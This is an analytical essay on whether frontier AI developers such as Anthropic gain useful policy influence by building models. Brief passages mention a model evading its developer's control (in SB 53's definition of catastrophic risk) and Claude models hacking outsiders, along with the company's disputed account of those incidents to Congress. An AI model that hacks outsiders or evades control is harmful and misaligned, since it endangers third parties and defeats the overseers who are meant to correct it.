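# A seat at the table as a reason to build frontier AI

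## What the argument claims and where AI policy is made

Some developers of advanced AI use the seat-at-the-table argument to justify building it. They argue that governments will write the rules for AI and will listen most to the companies that build the most capable systems. In their view, people who worry about the dangers of AI should therefore build such systems themselves, so that they can press for safer rules.

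The case for a company to build frontier AI that it thinks could be catastrophic, in order to gain a seat at the table, depends on four steps. First, government decisions have to affect how dangerous AI becomes. Second, governments have to listen more to companies that build AI than to people who know as much but don't build it. Third, those companies have to use their influence for safety, even when doing so costs them money. Fourth, what they achieve has to outweigh the harm of adding another strong competitor to the race. The first step is the easiest to accept, and the dispute is over the other three. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models and the usual example in this debate, accepts the first step. Its *Policy* page describes governments as the only actors able to set industry-wide rules with the force of law.

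### Frontier developers and their reasons for building

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The amount of computation is only a stand-in for capability, and the law requires a state department to review the definitions every year.

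Sources differ slightly on which companies count as frontier AI developers in late 2026. All of them include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind) and Meta. Those four took part when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the risk of AI agents getting out of control inside the companies that make them, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies under SB 53 at roughly five to eight and adds Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI, which some reports now call SpaceX AI, signed a White House safety accord in September alongside the main four. Nvidia also signed, though its main business is selling chips. The July 2026 ranking by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that grades companies on safety, also included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai from China and Mistral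 from France, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Far fewer of these companies give safety as a main reason for building at all. Anthropic, the clearest case, wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it exists in large part because safety research has to be done on frontier systems. That reason is different from wanting a seat at the table, though people often confuse the two.

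The research argument is that some dangers appear only in very capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones, so a researcher without such models cannot study the problem. The displacement argument, also common, is that somebody will build these systems regardless, so it is better for a careful developer to take the place a careless one would otherwise fill. Neither argument depends on influencing policy, since a laboratory could do excellent safety research or win customers from a reckless rival without affecting any law. If small models turned out to be good enough for safety research, that would weaken the research argument but not the seat-at-the-table argument. Evidence for one of the three arguments is therefore not evidence for the others, even when the same company makes all of them.

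### Access, credibility, influence and a gain in safety

"A seat at the table" can mean four things. *Access* means policymakers invite a company, consult it or brief it. *Credibility* means they believe what it tells them. *Influence* means they make a decision they would not have made without the company. A *gain in safety* means that decision reduces the risk itself.

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains a frontier model, and a senator drafting an AI bill invites its chief scientist to brief her staff every month. The staff trust him. The senator has already decided, after reading a university report, to require testing by outsiders. The chief scientist recommends the same thing, and she writes it into the bill. Larkfield credits its seat at the table, but she would have written the same clause if the company had never existed. Larkfield had access and credibility, but it had no influence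 on the bill and made nobody safer by taking part. Now suppose Larkfield did change the bill, by persuading the senator to exempt models that a company uses only internally. It would then have had influence, but it would probably have increased the risk.

Both judgments depend on a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened otherwise. A frontier developer can be compared with a world in which it never existed, or with one in which its founders spent the same money and talent outside frontier development, perhaps on an independent testing institute or on advocacy. The second comparison is less favorable to the developer, because the effort still goes to safety and the race has one fewer entrant. It is also harder to check, because nobody can observe an institute that was never set up.

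In practice, a group can have access to policymakers and still not get the decision it wants. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed a broad AI bill at a committee hearing in Connecticut in March 2026 and wrote in May to ask for a veto. The governor signed the bill anyway, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

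Credibility and influence can also conflict. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, the policy writer Leicht argues that a laboratory that wants everyone to believe its warnings does better to look neutral, because listeners will discount what it says once it is on record fighting for controversial laws. He adds that a company that keeps more distance from the Trump administration than its competitors do will lose short-term influence. If Leicht is right, a developer cannot accumulate all four goods just by growing larger, and has to give up some of one to get more of another.

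### What counts as a safety goal

The argument is about reducing the risk that someone uses AI to do catastrophic harm and the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Privacy, jobs and child protection are also serious subjects of AI policy, but the argument does not rest on them.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The law lists three ways this could happen. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

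People who share these goals still disagree, sometimes bitterly, about which laws serve them. The most contentious issue is preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same matter. In the autumn of 2026 it emerged that Anthropic had given a few congressional offices draft text for a federal AI safety law that would have displaced some state rules. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, defended the idea as a trade in which states give up a narrow part of their power and the country gets a stronger and broader standard than states could achieve one by one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who takes the catastrophic risks at least as seriously as Anthropic does, replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was nowhere near a very strong federal standard. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026),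 he judged it not clearly better than passing nothing.

That dispute depends on a forecast about Congress. Giving up some state power sacrifices little if Congress will pass a strong law and keep it up to date, but it harms safety if Congress will pass a weak law and then leave it alone for years. Anthropic has since changed its position. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal minimum requirements that leave states free to go further, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). So even when a developer changes a law with good intentions, someone still has to show that the change improved safety.

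### Who makes the rules

**US state legislatures.** To become law, a state AI bill needs a majority in the legislature and, usually, the governor's signature. A CCIA economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Companies and experts testify at committee hearings, write to legislators and governors, and sometimes propose bills themselves.

California shows several of these routes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and much broader frontier AI bill, then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Anthropic commented on the group's draft. SB 53 was intended to put the report's recommendations into law, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists three groups as SB 53's sources, none of which builds frontier models: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic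 Security California Action.

The federal government can also pressure states. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill on frontier AI passed a House committee without dissent in 2026 but died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that the bill was "unfixable".

A bill becomes law when both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber override his veto. Committee chairs largely control which bills advance, and the sponsors' staff write and rewrite the text, so a company that wants to change a clause goes to them. Some companies employ large teams for this. Anthropic planned to triple its policy staff and open a permanent Washington office in spring 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026).

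*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and will take over in January 2027, which will change whom it is worth AI developers talking to. Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies, so developers may be summoned to hearings as well as invited. A new cross-party House caucus on AI safety also plans to draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies whenever an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. Developers will presumably be among the first people it calls.

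**The White House and the Commerce Department.** The executive branch can act without a vote, but a later administration can undo its actions just as quickly. President Trump repealed his predecessor's main AI order on the first day of his second term. His own order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Whether a president can do more than that is disputed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor any agency can cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

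The Commerce Department matters because it licenses exports of advanced chips and houses the government's centre for testing AI models. The centre is small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director, according to an Associated Press report in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that this will let the White House soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

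Because so few people decide AI policy here, companies often get heard through personal contact with them. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that Trump signed the September accord after a lunch with AI executives and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". Outside experts have a formal route through the president's council of science and technology advisers, which Trump has asked for a report on AI's risks. But the head of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, also advises Trump on science and technology, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

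**The European Union.** The European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, amend and adopt them, as they did with the AI Act in 2024. The Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice tells developers how they can meet their duties. Independent experts drafted the code, with rounds of comment from companies, academics and civil society groups, so developers had to persuade the experts rather than write the text themselves. California makes developers publish basic facts about each new model, whereas comparable disclosures under the EU act go to regulators rather than the public, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out.

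**International summits.** Governments have met at AI summits since 2023. The host decides much of the agenda and the guest list, and the governments negotiate a joint declaration that is not legally binding. Scientists contribute through an international report on AI safety that governments commissioned at the first summit. Companies attend and can make their own promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and dealing with what they found, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, by METR's count.

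## The case that influence requires building

OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that an organization that wants AI to go well has to build it. Influence over governments is only one of their reasons, and they have emphasized it more at some times than at others.

### What the companies have written

The shortest version of the case is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, the company's statement of principles. OpenAI wrote that to deal with the impact on society of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It gave no reason. It may have meant that governments ignore people who only advocate, which is the seat-at-the-table argument. It could also have meant something different, that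 whoever builds AGI will decide how people use it, whatever governments do.

In its Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI worried that a race in the last stages of development would leave no time for precautions. A developer that really would stand aside adds less to the race than one that wouldn't, though nobody has seen the promise tested.

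The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company's newer statements have a different emphasis. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote as OpenAI's chief executive that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not just from AI labs. OpenAI (2026) added in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that no single organization should shape AI's future, and that companies building the technology owe the public a clear account of their policy positions. None of this strictly contradicts the Charter, since someone can think that governments ought to decide and also that they listen mostly to builders.

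Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* defends building frontier AI mainly as necessary for research, but one passage gives a reason that involves governments. Anthropic described three scenarios based on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the worst, nobody can make it safe, and Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. Anthropic expected that only large models could supply this evidence.

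The fullest statement of this case is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). It argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, so a careful developer can reduce the danger from everyone's models as well as its own. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which rivals adopt the safety techniques that the careful developer publishes. Its good practices attract talented people, and other companies match those practices to compete for staff. The developer also publishes analyses of risk that help the public oversee the industry, and it argues for laws.

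Amodei gave an example from hiring. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This kind of influence works on competitors and doesn't depend on access to policymakers, so only part of Amodei's case requires a seat at the table.

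His standard of success is that Anthropic should leave the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist, which is the easier of the two counterfactual comparisons to pass. He did acknowledge a cost. A leading company pulls others upward with more force, but being ahead also accelerates the field. (How far the argument requires a developer to lead is a separate dispute.)

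Amodei also rejected a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that people can build AI safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The argument depends heavily on a pause being infeasible. If one were feasible, a company worried about catastrophe could use its influence to ask for it, and training the next model in the meantime would be much harder to justify.

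### How building could bring influence

The case that influence requires building must explain why a legislator would listen more to a company that builds AI than to a professor who studies it. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach lists policy credibility and the ability to hire the best alignment researchers among the things that frontier status gives Anthropic. At least five mechanisms could produce that credibility or turn it into influence, and some depend much more on building than others do.

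One source of influence is technical knowledge. An official who drafts a testing rule has to decide which models it covers, which dangers to test for and how long the tests may take. A developer's staff know from their work how models behave during training and which tests miss things. They explain this to the official, who writes a rule that catches more of the danger. OpenAI describes its lobbying in roughly these terms, as giving policymakers insight into AI and its effects on society. Some of this knowledge is hard to get from outside a developer. Anthropic argued in 2023 that researchers who can only query a finished model can't do the necessary work on its inner workings or its training.

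Officials do ask for this kind of help. Anthropic drafted its federal bill because policymakers wanted to see its proposals in that form, according to the statement by Cimino that Mowshowitz quotes. But expertise can also irritate the people a company hopes to persuade. In September 2026, Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI development. It got the attention of Congress that day, and two representatives asked for more than he had offered. Representative Ro Khanna replied that AI executives act like priests who speak Latin to keep everyone else in the dark, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Khanna wanted a ban on self-improving AI, along with criminal penalties. Representative Ted Lieu thanked Amodei for his leadership and then asked whether he would certify that he could turn his models off.

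A developer can also show that a safeguard is practical. Suppose a bill requires outside audits, and its opponents testify that audits will delay every new model by six months. A company that has already gone through audits and still released its models on time can refute this from its own records, whereas a professor can only offer an estimate. A developer's endorsement of a bill can also suggest that its requirements are manageable. In May 2026 the Illinois House passed SB 315, which requires outside auditors to check that the largest developers follow their own safety policies. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic suggested that frontier companies did not expect compliance to be onerous. That should reassure a legislator who worries about the burden on developers, but it is less reassuring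 to one who worries about safety, since a requirement can be easy to meet because it changes little.

People discount claims that would make the speaker richer, so they have more reason to believe a company that asks for rules that will cost it money. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. Anthropic would be among the first companies restricted by the proposal, which would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations at companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

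This works only if the speaker bears a real burden, at least as heavy as the one its rivals bear. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" for supporting SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the accusation "perplexing", and Amodei pointed out that the bill's revenue threshold exempted startups.

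The suspicion was harder to answer in July 2026. Dozens of technology companies had signed a letter against curbs on open-weight models, which users can download and modify. Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, did not sign. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Sacks was among those who said the company was lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors. Amodei denied this, said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models, and asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models. He may well be sincere, but his position also suits his business, so a legislator can't infer his sincerity from it. A professor with nothing to sell has no commercial interest to testify against, but she also has less suspicion to overcome.

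Of the ways to influence policy, breaking the industry's united opposition to a bill most clearly requires building frontier AI. Legislators who vote for a bill that every developer opposes have to explain why the whole industry is wrong. If one major developer supports the bill, hesitant legislators can cite that support, and the other developers can no longer speak for the whole industry. No number of professors could have the same effect. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, according to The Decoder. When endorsing the bill, the company said that it would prefer federal rules but that advances in AI would not wait for consensus in Washington. Still, a developer's support matters only if the bill needed it. SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously despite opposition from several trade groups, so it didn't need the developers' endorsements unless they were the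 reason the vote was so lopsided.

Finally, a developer can warn governments with evidence from its own models by publishing tests that show a model can do something dangerous. Officials who would ignore a forecast may act on a demonstration. Amodei says that Anthropic has seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with biological weapons, and that it has blocked potential attempts at such misuse. An outsider could hardly have found this first. But the warning comes only after somebody has built the dangerous model, and the company issuing it has commercial reasons to play down its own incidents.

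### Calvin's criticism and Amodei's reply

In October 2026, after Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill leaked, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of nine things the company had done over the past year and asked, in effect, what Anthropic was. Amodei wrote a long public reply. Mowshowitz set out Calvin's list and reprinted the reply. He praised the reply's substance but did not agree with all of it.

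Four of Calvin's complaints were about speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, which it had confirmed in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). It had made deals for $500 billion in computing power. Its model Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, and the company was spending massively on computation to accelerate AI research. Amodei answered that all this was ordinary business and predated his call to slow down.

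That is a better answer to a charge of hypocrisy than to a charge of harm, because chips and data centers speed up development no matter when a company ordered them. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that each version of Claude directly accelerates the development of the next, according to an AFP report published by Antena 3, *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând*.

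Calvin's next two complaints were about Anthropic's safety policies. The company had rewritten its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. It had also become the first developer to supplement such a policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which set no binding rules for models the company uses internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

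The remaining three were about how Anthropic had dealt with government:

- It had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back.
- It had commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place".
- It had given Congress the draft bill, which Calvin criticized for displacing state law and for making it enormously hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous model.

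Amodei took responsibility for all three and agreed that the company could have handled them better. According to Mowshowitz, he also seemed to think that the right number of such errors is not zero. These are the most damaging items on the list for the seat-at-the-table argument. Anthropic was using its seat when it wrote to Congress and circulated a bill, and its own chief executive thinks it did so badly. The letter is a particular problem for the idea that developers will warn governments, because Anthropic was explaining its own model's misbehavior to the people who might regulate it.

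Amodei then offered nine choices from the same year that he said had been costly to Anthropic and good for safety:

- It played a "key role" in SB 53 and other state laws while AI regulation was very unpopular, and argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.
- It filters biological questions so strictly that it blocks legitimate work by biologists, and competitors advertise their looser filters.
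- It had models of its powerful Mythos class in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, puts the delay at four months. Until then only selected partners could use them, for cyberdefense.
- Amodei publicly called in June for the government to have the power to block model releases.
- It took a public stand against the Defense Department in February that could have seriously damaged its future.
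- It kept supporting export controls on chips to China, against the views of partners on whom it depends.
- It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through third countries.
- It publishes long and detailed reports on the risks of its models.
- It contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz accepted that these choices had cost Anthropic a great deal, though he thought that other legitimate considerations had forced several of them. The list is good evidence that the company will give up money for safety, but much weaker evidence that it has influence. Strict biology filters and a delayed release make Anthropic's own products safer whether or not anyone in government notices. Only the work on state laws, the call for power to block releases and the support for export controls were direct attempts to change policy. On SB 53, Amodei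 said that there were many stakeholders and that Anthropic was not "the limiting factor" in the bill's strength. By his account, Anthropic didn't weaken the bill, but it also failed to get the stronger one it asked for.

Anthropic has made further sacrifices since the exchange. It postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, InfoCom reports. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. This difference helps explain why a safety-motivated developer would want legislation. A company that waits three months alone may fall behind, but a law would make its rivals wait too.

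### The premises as arithmetic

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the argument's premises about influence, safety, the counterfactual and the harm of building interact.

Suppose Congress is considering a law on testing that would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The law would have a 22% chance of passing if Larkfield, the imaginary developer described earlier, did not exist, and has a 30% chance with Larkfield arguing for it. The expected reduction in risk is the chance of passage multiplied by the law's effect.

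| Situation | Chance that the law passes | Reduction in risk if it passes | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield does not exist | 22% | 2.0 points | 0.44 points |
| Larkfield supports the law as written | 30% | 2.0 points | 0.60 points |
| Larkfield supports the law but weakens it | 30% | 1.4 points | 0.42 points |
| The founders fund an advocacy group instead | 27% | 2.0 points | 0.54 points |

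If Larkfield supports the law as written, its seat lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.16 points. Building its models must add less risk than that, or the world would be safer without the company. That limit is small, even though Larkfield has raised the law's chances by more than a third.

Now suppose that Larkfield's lobbyists also win amendments that cut the law's effect from 2 points to 1.4. The law is still more likely to pass with Larkfield's support, and the company can truthfully say that it helped. But the expected reduction falls to 0.42 points, compared with 0.44 without the company, so Larkfield's seat at the table does slight harm even without counting the risk from the models. With these numbers, amendments that remove about 27% of the law's effect cancel out the benefit of Larkfield's support.

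The test is even harder to pass when Larkfield is compared with the advocacy group. If the founders could have raised the law's chances to 27% without training any models, Larkfield's advantage over that alternative is only 0.06 points, so its models must add less than 0.06 points of risk. Someone who thinks legislators ignore advocates would put the group's figure close to 22%, which would bring the allowed risk back up to almost 0.16 points.

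A real developer tries to affect many laws and its rivals' behavior, so its total gain could be much larger than the gain from one bill. The harm also recurs, because a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep training new models. Amodei starts by assuming that a sizable number of actors can already build powerful AI. This makes the added risk from one more developer look smaller. But it also means governments already have builders to consult, so a new developer's seat is worth much less unless the company will tell them something the others won't.

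## The case that experts can influence policy without building

Governments can also take advice from scientists, evaluators and policy specialists who don't work for a frontier developer. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think advising from outside is a better way to influence policy than building frontier AI. They argue that an adviser with nothing to sell is easier to believe than a company and can ask for rules that no company would accept. They also argue that the money and talent going into a safety-motivated developer would do more good in organizations that test AI models or campaign for laws.

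Miotti, Amadori and Alfour's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* gives a detailed plan for influencing policy without building frontier AI. They write for ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants an international ban on building artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people.

### Advice from people with nothing to sell

A developer that warns about AI is describing its own product, and listeners can dismiss the warning for opposite reasons. Some suspect exaggeration. Many of the industry's most vocal critics think such warnings are self-serving because they make AI companies seem more valuable and powerful, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*. Others believe the warning and ask why the company is still building AI.

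David Sacks has attacked Anthropic both for warning about AI and for building it despite those warnings. He accused the company of regulatory capture (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*), treating its warnings as self-serving. In September 2026, when he no longer advised Trump, he told CBS News that it made no sense for Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to run a frontier AI company if he thought frontier AI would end humanity. Sacks said Amodei should explain how to make it safe or step aside, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. By early October, Senator Bernie Moreno had accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, Stan (2026) reports in *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*.

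Critics can't accuse a professor who builds no models of advertising her own, or tell her to stop building, so they have to argue that she is wrong. But people without a product can still have an agenda, and a campaign group needs donors and attention much as a company needs customers. For example, a commenter on Alfour's *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) guessed that ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes had really been an attempt to slow AI down. The group maintains that the campaign was sincere.

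### Freedom to ask for stricter rules

An outside expert can ask a government to halt frontier development, license it, or make developers pay for any harm their models do. A company's lobbyist would struggle to ask for a halt, because investors have put in money expecting future models. ControlAI doesn't have this constraint because it has no models of its own. Amodei has asked for rules that would cost Anthropic a lot, including a government power to block releases, but he rejects a pause.

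Miotti and colleagues think companies hold back even when they describe the danger. Altman once wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator asked whether he had meant the effect on jobs, they write, Altman did not correct the senator and talked about employment. They add that Anthropic's head of growth recently said the company constantly adjusts its communications to be "softer".

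Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, makes a similar complaint. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you can do it more safely than your competitors, but he is sure that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He thinks Anthropic's leaders neglect that duty. Soares writes that when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high". That may be what Amodei believes. But if Soares is right, Anthropic has the audience that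 a seat at the table is supposed to provide and isn't telling that audience the most important thing.

People outside the industry show this kind of caution too. Alfour complains that many think tanks, which have no models to sell, almost never mention extinction plainly to policymakers, because they worry about respectability and about which ideas politicians will tolerate. People who want officials to keep inviting them have a reason to sound moderate wherever they work.

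When an outside expert asks for a particular safeguard, developers can reasonably object that she can't show its drawbacks. For example, only Anthropic could report that its strict biology filters still block legitimate work after months of effort to improve them, as Amodei did in the reply that Mowshowitz reprinted. This objection is weaker against a ban. ControlAI admits that a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and it thinks that avoiding extinction justifies giving them up.

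### Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks laid the groundwork for current AI systems, left Google in May 2023 at 75. He wrote on Twitter that he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He denied leaving to criticize the company, which he said had acted very responsibly.

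He gave a fuller account to Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*. He said age was making technical work harder because he had to remember so many fine details. He also wanted to tell the public how responsible Google had been, and thought people would be more likely to believe him if he no longer worked there. He added that people who work for an organization censor themselves, even when nobody tells them what to say.

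Hinton's point, therefore, was that working at a company affects what employees are willing to say and whether the public believes them. He wasn't accusing Google of silencing him or behaving badly, and his point applies as much to a careful company as to a reckless one. An Anthropic scientist who sincerely thinks Anthropic is the safest developer would be more convincing if she didn't work there.

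Yet Hinton is an awkward example for people who think that building is unnecessary. He had worked for Google since it bought his company for $44 million in 2012, and his alarm came partly from one of its products. He told Lazarus he was shocked that a Google language model called PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He concluded that digital intelligence might be better than human intelligence. DW reports that after leaving Google, he said scientists should not expand AI further until they understood whether they could control it. But at the time he saw no chance of a pause, because he thought China would carry on if the West stopped.

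Hinton resigned a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, when ChatGPT had already made the public worry about AI. Developers can argue that politicians listen to professors about AI only because companies built something that politicians could try for themselves. Campaigners also rely on the authority of the people they criticize. The evidence Alfour shares most often with lawmakers is a short statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and he points out that the chief executives of AI companies signed it as well as leading academics.

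All this shows that outside experts benefit when somebody builds frontier AI, but it doesn't show that people worried about AI need to build it themselves. OpenAI would have released ChatGPT whether or not Anthropic existed, and one more chief executive's signature adds little to a statement several have already signed.

### Leicht's argument about conflicting roles

A company might hope to combine the professor's credibility with the developer's knowledge. Leicht argued in late 2025 that Anthropic was attempting something like this and couldn't sustain it. It wanted to be a neutral source of information about AI's effects and also an advocate whose support for a bill showed legislators that industry could accept it. It was also a political outlier that kept its distance from the Trump administration. Each role is useful but makes the others harder to play.

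Suppose Anthropic publishes evidence that hackers are using its models, as it did that autumn. If it is also lobbying for AI laws, its opponents will suspect that it chose the most frightening case it could find, and they will discount the evidence. The company then has a reason to publish something more alarming next time, which its opponents will discount too. Leicht thought the suspicion did the damage whether or not it was true, and he didn't accuse Anthropic of exaggerating.

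Anthropic's value as a voice of industry also declines as it moves away from other companies, because legislators can infer less from its support for a bill about what those companies could accept. Its distance from the administration weakens its position further, since opponents can then call both its data and its proposals partisan.

Outside experts can work in separate organizations, so one group can test models and stay out of politics while another campaigns for a ban, and neither has to answer for what the other says. A single company can't divide the work this way, however carefully it chooses its words.

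Leicht thought Anthropic had to stay at the frontier to remain relevant, but he wanted it to do less politics and concentrate on supplying reliable information. He expected AI laws to pass when one side defeated the other, so the endorsement of a company standing between them would matter less and less. If he is right, campaigning is better left to outside experts, while developers supply the data.

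### Evidence that only developers have

Many safety advocates hope for a "warning shot", a small disaster or near miss that persuades governments to act before a large one. This requires someone to recognize AI's role in the event. If hackers shut down a hospital, an outside expert can see the damage but may be unable to tell that an AI model planned the attack. The model's developer can check its usage records. Leicht argues that few others could credibly announce a warning shot, and that people would have some reason to believe a developer because a false alarm would hurt its industry. The problem will get worse if companies keep their most capable models for internal use, since outsiders may not know what those models can do.

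Campaigners already depend on evidence from tests of other people's models. A critic of Alfour picked five members of Parliament at random from those who had signed ControlAI's statement and searched for what they were saying about AI. He found one speech on superintelligence, by Ben Lake, who spent much of it on experiments by Apollo, an organization that evaluates AI models. Apollo can run such experiments without building a frontier model, but only if someone else builds one and gives it access.

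The company that gives outside experts their evidence need not be a safety-motivated developer. METR's assessment of rogue AI agents covered Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and a law could force every company to open its records to inspectors. A safety-motivated developer contributes something extra only if it reveals things that its rivals would hide and that no inspector could get at. It also has to describe them fairly. Anthropic failed to do so when it wrote to Congress about Claude's hacking, and Amodei has admitted that the matter was handled poorly.

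Working for a developer doesn't guarantee access to the best models. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, says many of his colleagues feel they have to join the industry to work on those models. But some company employees report having little more access than academics do, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

### The same money and people outside a developer

Miotti and colleagues estimate that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence with a budget of $50 million a year, and about a 30% chance with $500 million. The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months. It would also buy around 2 billion views of ControlAI's advertisements in the United States.

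They think this could work so cheaply because most lawmakers have never heard anyone explain the danger plainly, and almost nobody wants to risk extinction once they have. Campaigns over abortion or marijuana cost hundreds of millions of dollars because each side has to outspend the other. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a 2026 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people compare ways of doing good, also judged further funding for the group's work with lawmakers likely to be among the most cost-effective options. It based this on what about three advisers had done in Britain.

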